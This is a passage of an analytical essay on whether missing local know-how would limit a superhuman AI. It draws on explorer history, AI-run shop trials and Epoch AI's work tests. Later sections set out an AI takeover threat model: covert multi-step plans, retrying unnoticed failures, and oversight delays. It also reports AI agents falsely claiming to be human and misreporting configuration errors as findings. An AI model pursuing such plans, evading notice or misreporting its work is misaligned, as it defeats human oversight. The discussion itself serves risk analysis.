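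Camara-Leret and Bascompte worked from published records, so these figures do not measure how much knowledge is missing from print. A language model may have been trained on records of all 12,495 uses. A remedy that several peoples share would also look unique if researchers had interviewed only one of them, and a recorded use does not prove that the plant works. The study does suggest that one people's records are a poor substitute for another's. If nobody wrote down what a group knows, an AI will probably not find most of it in books about the group's neighbours.

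Even published records can leave out what an outsider needs. *The forest of knowledge under global change*, a 2026 paper on the Amazon, draws on 76,390 reports of how people use native plants. About 36 per cent of the reports do not specify those people's language. A reader of such a report may learn that a plant is useful, but not whose practice it was or whom to ask about it.

Most Indigenous names for plants and animals in Papua New Guinea have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, the country's common language, and nobody has matched them to scientific species, according to *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*. An AI might therefore have read that people eat a certain leaf but not know which plant it comes from.

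*Nine Centuries, Seven Words* (2026) describes villages in southern Italy where a minority dialect has almost disappeared. People there first stopped gathering wild plants, then forgot the details of how to prepare them, and kept the names longest. Nearly everyone who still used the names was over sixty. If other places follow the same order, a word list collected late in a language's decline may look like a record of plant knowledge but lack most of the useful part.

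### Recognising a plant in the field

Written knowledge about a wild food helps only someone who can recognize the plant. King had walked past nardoo for days, thinking it was clover.

In 2023 Hodgson and colleagues, a group of Australian toxicologists and fungus specialists, reported that the best of three phone apps correctly identified 49 per cent of 78 wild mushrooms from photographs. That result is too old to be a good guide to the models of late 2026, but even a very accurate model would need to be used with care. If an adviser identifies 95 per cent of species correctly and a party gathers 20 kinds of wild food, the chance of at least one wrong name is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent, assuming the errors are independent.

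Most misidentifications would do no harm, so the adviser could concentrate on those that might. It could ask someone to smell the mushroom, cut its stem, dig up its base or leave its cap on paper overnight to see the colour of its spores. These checks give information that a single photograph doesn't contain. The adviser would also have to know what grows nearby. People from south-east Asia who knew how to pick paddy straw mushrooms safely at home have died abroad after eating death caps that they mistook for them.

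### Building a laser from published papers

Some know-how never reaches print because it is tacit. This happens in laboratory work as well as in building snow huts. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a kind of carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The builders were trained scientists who could read about the design in journals.

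Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none of the builders he studied got a laser to work from written sources alone. The successful builders had been in personal contact with someone who had already made one. Talking to a go-between who knew about the laser but had never built one was not enough.

One difficulty was that the wire between the laser's electrode and the capacitor, which stores the electric charge, had to be short, and the early builders did not know this. Someone who closely copied a working laser would get a short wire without thinking about it, but someone working from a circuit diagram could easily make it too long, because the diagram shows how the parts connect but not how far apart they are.

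Secrecy explains some of the failures, because the laboratories were competing and sometimes kept details back. The length of the wire also did not have to stay tacit, since builders could explain it in a sentence once they realised that it mattered. A superhuman AI might have suspected the wire without visiting anyone, because physicists already knew that a longer wire slows a sudden rise in current. But it would probably have identified other possible causes as well, and someone would have had to rebuild the laser to find out which was responsible.

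### An AI shopkeeper

Businesses have local know-how too, and AI companies have begun to test how their models cope without it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shopkeeper, called Claudius, at one point insisted that it was a human in a blue blazer. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss.

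Some of Claudius's mistakes look like a newcomer's ignorance. It charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero that employees could take free from a nearby fridge, and it continued after a customer pointed this out. It also gave discounts to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When someone questioned this, it announced that it would stop, then started again within days. In both cases Claudius had lacked a local fact, but learning it did not change its behaviour for long.

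For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, better tools for tracking stock and customers. Claudius had tended to answer requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date, so Anthropic added procedures that made it look up both before replying. Anthropic compares such checklists to institutional memory, because they keep new employees from repeating old mistakes. With these changes the shop mostly stopped losing money, though nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the procedures.

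Giving Claudius an AI chief executive, another agent called Seymour Cash, helped less. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but Seymour also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Both agents favoured an employee's plan to fix the price of a future onion delivery until someone told them about a 1958 American law against trading onion futures. The law is in print and well known as a curiosity, so it was very likely in the models' training data, but neither agent brought it up when it was relevant.

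Customers also exploited the shopkeeper's good nature. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) notes that Wall Street Journal reporters had talked a similar vending machine into giving away its entire stock.

### Luna's shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs then tried running a shop on an ordinary street. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. The shop opened on 10 April 2026. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on a New York Times report, says Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna found contractors, wrote job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired two shop assistants.

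Luna, an AI managing a shop in San Francisco, could set up a shop in general but made poor decisions about this one. It kept ordering candles. It bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and then put them on sale. Mistakes in the rota closed the shop for several days. It also scheduled too few people for the weekend rush, and changed the plan after talking to the staff, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

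According to the same summary, the shop lost about $13,000 early on, and Luna estimated that it needed to earn $500 a day, with rent alone coming to about $250. Luna expected to make a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In September a visitor still found no customers. Many new shops run by people also lose money, and Andon Labs did not run a second shop under a human manager, so the losses are weak evidence about how Luna compares with a person.

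The best-documented lapse by Luna, an AI store manager, came from forgetting, not from missing knowledge. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and someone had to remind it. Better record-keeping would probably have prevented this.

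### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Running a shop tests many abilities at once. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead tested models on separate pieces of its own work and marked the results as it would an employee's. The October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100 per cent would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

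The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected each piece of that work or sent it back for changes. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that called for judgement.

Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's house style. The model did not pick up what the examples had in common and crammed in too much information, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. In a pilot experiment, Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. A researcher who had made that mistake before would probably have checked the settings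 first.

By November the newest Claude had improved a great deal. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports scores of 82 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 65 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one, analysing a data centre. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings.

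The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This makes the problem harder to fix, because a model that cannot identify the better version will not improve much by reviewing its own drafts and needs an editor.

A model may fail the test because it doesn't know what Epoch wants or because it can't do the work, so the test does not measure local know-how alone. A capable new employee might also fall short in the first week. Some of the gaps are closing quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

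### Which gaps more reading would close

We can test whether an agent is failing for lack of information by giving it the information. Gemini won nearly all of the DiG-bench games when researchers told it the rules, so the rules were most of what it lacked. Claudius kept charging for Coke Zero after a customer had told it that the drink was free from a fridge, so it was failing for some other reason.

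By this standard, extra text would help most where someone has already worked out what matters and written it down for strangers, as with the wetting method. It would help much less with knowledge that is unwritten or changes from week to week.

| What the agent lacks | Would more reading help? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| How to remove cyanide from cassava flour | Yes | A cook to follow the steps |
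| How much cyanide is in this batch | No | A test kit |
| Which species a village name refers to | Only if someone has matched them | A speaker who can point to the plant |
| How to make a fishing net | Partly | Fibre and practice |
| A policy the agent wrote and forgot | No, unless it rereads its own files | Better memory |
| What makes a graphic good enough to publish | Partly | An editor's comments on its drafts |

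Even written information can be hard to use when it is scattered. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a June 2026 test in which models had to complete projects using thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 per cent of the tasks. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. Newer models have probably improved, since the files contain all the information they need.

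When Burke's men found the camp deserted on 7 June, they could not have learned from any written record where the Yandruwandha had gone. Someone had to follow the footprints, as King eventually did.

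## Whether the explorers' case applies to an AI inside human civilization

An AI that has read everything in print about nardoo is already much better prepared than Burke's party was. Even so, some writers use the explorers' deaths to argue that people have less to fear from superhuman AI than they think. The argument goes like this:

1. Capable, well-equipped people died in places where others lived well, because they lacked inherited know-how.
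2. They could not have worked out that know-how by thinking, at least not in time.
3. An AI that tried to gain power over people would also need know-how that it did not have.
4. Superior intelligence alone would therefore not give an AI a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to get its way against everyone else.

Cooper Creek supports the claim about the explorers too weakly for the argument, because the men may simply have gathered too little food. The claim about thinking is strongest where harm is slow, rare or hidden. But the explorers' histories give no evidence that an AI would lack the know-how it needed. Whether it would depends on what it can read, whom it can ask, how much time it has and what it is trying to do.

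### Levy on culture and intelligence

The philosopher Neil Levy made an early version of this argument in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), using Franklin's and Burke's expeditions. He calls the opposing view the Martian model, after the film *The Martian*, whose stranded hero survives by scientific ingenuity. Levy thinks people expect a more intelligent machine to be more powerful because they credit human success to intelligence. If culture deserves most of the credit, they have much less reason to expect this.

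Levy also cites an experiment in which adults showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake. The adults held the rake with its teeth down, so many sweets slipped through the gaps. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, while the children tended to copy what they had seen. Levy takes this as a sign that copying local methods served our ancestors better than trying to improve on them.

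But a language model also starts by copying, since it learns from what people have written. If copying matters more than ingenuity, that hardly counts against an AI trained on most of the world's text. Levy accepts that AIs could absorb human culture from digitised books and newspapers, though he doubts that text captures all practical skill. He adds that the world keeps changing, so an AI that had learned everything people know today would have to keep learning. He sees no reason why AIs could not do that too, and build a culture of their own.

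Levy's remaining reason for optimism is that groups reason better when their members disagree, because people are good at finding faults in one another's theories. AIs would therefore have a reason to let humans flourish as a source of different views. This is weak reassurance, because AIs might produce enough disagreement among themselves, as Levy concedes, and wanting people's opinions is not a reason to leave them in charge. Levy also says that his argument is not decisive.

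### Whether reading can replace practice

Later defenders put less weight on human evolution and more on the data an AI would need. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk about a 2025 paper he wrote with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. His example is the self-driving car, which took decades to develop. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he adds that much of this learning has to happen inside real organisations doing real tasks. Collecting the data takes time, and people may not want to suffer from an AI's early mistakes.

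An AI that redesigned itself would still face these delays. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that reading might not be enough, because most writing about a task describes it or gives advice without recording the steps someone took. Learning from it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself. Nobody has published a comparable archive of difficult negotiations, for example.

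Reed argues that simulations would not fill the gap because they would have to include the preferences of millions of people, which nobody knows until those people act. He compares the problem to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning a strategy that is useless within minutes because the other players do something he did not expect.

The explorers' case is a good argument against an AI becoming superhuman at everything while confined to a data centre. It is much weaker for an AI inside civilization, because Reed expects companies to supply the missing practice by putting AI to work throughout the economy. He thinks this will take longer than many forecasts assume, but not that it will fail.

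Cotra asked what evidence would suggest that practice in games and simulations was enough. Narayanan answered that strong transfer from games to more open-ended tasks would count against his view. The evidence since then is mixed, because the best agents have mastered the hidden-rule games of ARC-AGI-3 but still do not do Epoch AI's own work to an employee's standard.

### A model of how much intelligence speeds up discovery

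Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to put numbers on the argument. His simulated agents test ideas one at a time. With probability β, an agent picks the most productive idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. A more intelligent agent has a higher β. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, the chance that the next test is productive is:

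β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one idea in ten is productive. An agent with β = 0.9 then succeeds on 91 per cent of tests and one with β = 0.1 on 19 per cent, so the first makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. As productive ideas become rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of 9, the ratio of the two βs.

The length of each test matters more in this model. An agent that always chose the best idea needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests ran at digital speed, and 902 units when each test took 100 times as long.

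These figures illustrate the argument but do not prove it. The limit of 9 depends entirely on setting the less intelligent agent's β at 0.1, and nobody knows what value would represent a human scientist. Luuk also assumes that intelligence cannot shorten a test, but a chemist can shorten the test for cassava by measuring cyanide in the flour instead of waiting for konzo to appear.

In reply to the idea that a superhuman AI could skip the tests and rely on reasoning, Luuk cites the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle that physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. The example fairly shows how long confirmation can take, but an agent does not always need confirmation before it acts. If a mistake would do little harm, a prediction that is probably right may be good enough.

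He also allows two exceptions. An AI might already know enough to do great harm, or it might run its trials entirely on computers, where results come quickly.

### Asking and hiring people

An AI that lacks know-how can often pay someone who has it. Luna, for example, hired contractors for its shop in San Francisco. Such an employer benefits from its workers' tacit knowledge without learning it.

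Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander objects that evolution had no particular reason to bring human abilities close to the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes largely from tools, including AI, so people will improve as AI does. But even if they are right, an AI that pays fair wages does not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests.

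Hiring people helps an AI less if it cannot recognise good work, as Epoch's models could not, or does not act on what people tell it, as Claudius did not. An AI that wanted to hide its purpose also could not ask experts the most useful questions about how to achieve it, and staff who became suspicious could report the AI.

### Copying what one agent learns

Human know-how builds up slowly partly because people learn slowly and eventually die, so each generation has to repeat the apprenticeship. In the interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich tells Patel that men in hunting societies are strongest in their early twenties but hunt best between 36 and 40. At 18 they don't yet catch enough to feed themselves.

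AI systems could avoid much of it. Patel points out that a company could copy a trained AI with everything it knows, run any number of copies and let them communicate much faster than people can speak. He suggests that humans would look to these AIs like a small group cut off on an island. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also lists shared experience as an advantage of digital minds, since identical AIs could exchange the changes that learning makes to their networks.

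The same paper notes that watching someone else act may not be enough to learn how to act oneself. For example, a recording might show an Inuit hunter stepping onto one patch of ice and avoiding another that looks the same. He may have felt a difference through his boots that the recording does not capture, so an AI that copied his route on another day could fall through.

Henrich found Patel's idea interesting and said he had no strong opinions about it, but he raised several doubts:

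- Many innovations began as copying errors that happened to be improvements, so perfect copying would remove a source of new ideas.
- Chance meetings matter. Companies in Silicon Valley cite one another's patents more often when their employees use the same coffee shops.
- Wars, epidemics and bad weather force people to change their habits. A uniform population of AIs might receive too few such shocks.
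- A copied way of working may stop suiting its circumstances. If someone could preserve a successful company exactly, it might do badly ten years later.

Uniformity is probably the most serious of these problems. A thousand identical advisers who assumed that baking makes nardoo safe would all give the same bad advice. Programmers can more easily supply errors and chance meetings, by adding random variation and connecting copies that would not otherwise exchange information. Henrich suggested keeping many variants. An AI working in the real economy would also face the same shocks as everyone else.

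Another reply is that culture does explain human power, but an AI would not repeat the human leap. Our ancestors went from accumulating almost no culture to accumulating a great deal, which no other animal could match. An AI that accumulated culture somewhat faster than people would have no such advantage, because people already accumulate culture and could adopt many of the AI's discoveries. This seems right for an AI that is slightly better than people at learning and sharing. It is less convincing for millions of copies that learn much faster, especially if they do not share what they find with people.

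### Having years instead of weeks

If each round of trials took 30 days, the explorers had time for only two. An AI does not starve, and in ten years it could complete 121 rounds of that length. If a thousand copies each ran one trial per round, they could complete 121,000 trials. So an AI that can wait may be able to acquire even know-how that takes a long time to learn.

However, a company may replace the AI with a newer model while it waits, and people can use that time to improve their defences or develop rival systems. Luuk similarly points out that slow progress leaves time for limits on an AI's access and authority to take effect. The explorers' case therefore gives some reason to doubt that an AI could gain power in days or weeks, but much less reason to doubt that it could do so over a decade if nobody tried to prevent it.

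### Conquerors who lacked local know-how

Some outsiders succeeded in places they barely understood. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and little idea of what he would find. Two years later he took the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with an even smaller force. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually commanded about a thousand Europeans, had seized Goa, Malacca and other Indian Ocean ports for Portugal by 1513.

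In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses these cases to criticise a simple model of conquest in which nobody can take over without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He credits the conquerors' success to somewhat better technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors, given Cortés's weapons and trained to use them, would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did.

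The conquerors got much of their local know-how from allies, while Burke had no allies or interpreters. Perhaps 98 per cent of Cortés's army was Indigenous, including soldiers from Tlaxcala, a state with its own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Cortés could negotiate with his allies because he had two interpreters, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya and a woman named Malintzin who spoke both Maya and the Aztecs' language.

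The most common objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that the conquerors owed much of their success to disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before it fell, and epidemics eventually killed most of the population. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. He also argues that if disease destroyed 90 per cent of the American empires' strength, the conquerors still defeated opponents about a thousand times their size, rather than ten thousand times. Critics reply that a state that loses 90 per cent of its people loses far more than 90 per cent of its power, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo has kept his view after reading several histories, but the effect of disease in Mexico and Peru remains hard to separate from that of other factors.

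The conquerors also inherited a great deal of know-how, although it wasn't local. Spain had completed its long war against the Muslim states of Iberia in 1492 and had recently conquered the Canary Islands. Pizarro could follow Cortés's example. Their success is therefore poor evidence that intelligence can succeed without culture, and better evidence that experience gained in one place can work in another if local people supply the rest.

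Kokotajlo's cases have the same weakness as Henrich's, since he chose them because of how they ended. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had much the same weapons and background as Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have come out. The successful conquests show that a small force can sometimes win without knowing the country, but not how often.

### An undertaking without precedent

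Defenders of the explorers' argument have a better answer than any of these histories, which is that an AI trying to take control of the world would be attempting something nobody has done. It could not read about a tested method or hire someone with experience. The astronauts who reached the Moon also did something new, but engineers had spent years building rockets that failed, and the crews had practised in simulators. An AI with a secret plan could not rehearse it so openly.

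Some parts of such a plan would be familiar. People have written a great deal about raising money, breaking into computers and winning allies. But a long plan can fail even if each part is likely to work. Suppose it has 30 necessary steps and the AI has a 97 per cent chance of completing each. If the chances are independent, it completes all of them with this probability:

0.97^30 ≈ 0.40

If the AI can retry each failed step once, its chance of success per step rises to 99.91 per cent, and its chance of completing the plan to 97 per cent. Its success therefore depends heavily on whether it can fail without being noticed and try again. A failure that alerts people might end the attempt, much as one fatal meal would have ended Wills's experiments.

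People also respond to what an AI does, whereas nardoo did not respond to what Wills did. If someone notices an attack on a computer system, engineers can fix the vulnerability, and the same method may then fail. Institutions can make resistance routine by requiring several people to approve important actions. When Luuk added approval delays at ten steps of his digital simulation, the more intelligent agent's advantage fell from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. The delays slowed it proportionally more because it had wasted so little time on bad ideas.

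Even this answer has a gap, because an AI could get a lot of practice at managing people, negotiating and protecting computer systems by doing jobs people gave it. It might not need to seize power either. Cotra asked Narayanan whether competition would lead companies to let AI make their decisions, leaving human executives in charge in name only. He agreed that the world is heading that way, though he expects it to take decades and doubts that it is a safety risk. If he is right about the direction, people would hand over authority to AI gradually, with each step setting a precedent for the next.

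### What limits the returns to intelligence

Whether an AI can replace missing know-how depends on what else the task requires. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in a 2024 essay asking how much extra intelligence would help with each task. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) reproduces his analogy of an air force that has run out of planes and would gain nothing from more pilots. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive guide to the idea, lists his five limiting factors, which apply to the explorers as well as to an AI.

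| Limit | At Cooper Creek | For an AI inside civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments take time | A bad diet might take weeks to show its effects | The same delays, but years to wait and many trials at once |
| Some data does not exist yet | Nobody had measured what was in nardoo | It can read existing data but must collect the rest |
| Some systems are too complex to predict | Fish and plants varied with the season | It may not foresee how millions of people will react |
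| People may refuse to help | The Yandruwandha moved away | Staff, regulators and rivals can refuse or resist |
| Physical laws | The men needed as much energy as they used | It needs electricity and working machines |

Complexity may be the hardest of these limits to overcome. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in the real world, because noisy data about a chaotic process contain limited information. A superhuman AI would face that limit too, although it might extract more from the data than people do.

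In a longer extract on the website Brothers Judd, Amodei says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" but finds it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would barely speed up progress. Reed notes that Amodei expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade. Someone can therefore accept all five limits and still expect biology to advance five to ten times faster.

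The explorers' argument still applies to an AI that has little time, or no access to people and what they know. Such an AI could not count on intelligence to supply know-how that takes a long time to develop or was never recorded. Even an AI with good access would probably need real trials before it could do something unprecedented against people who were resisting. But the argument offers little reassurance about an AI that people teach, employ and trust for many years, because its situation would be much closer to Amundsen's when he learned to live on King William Island.
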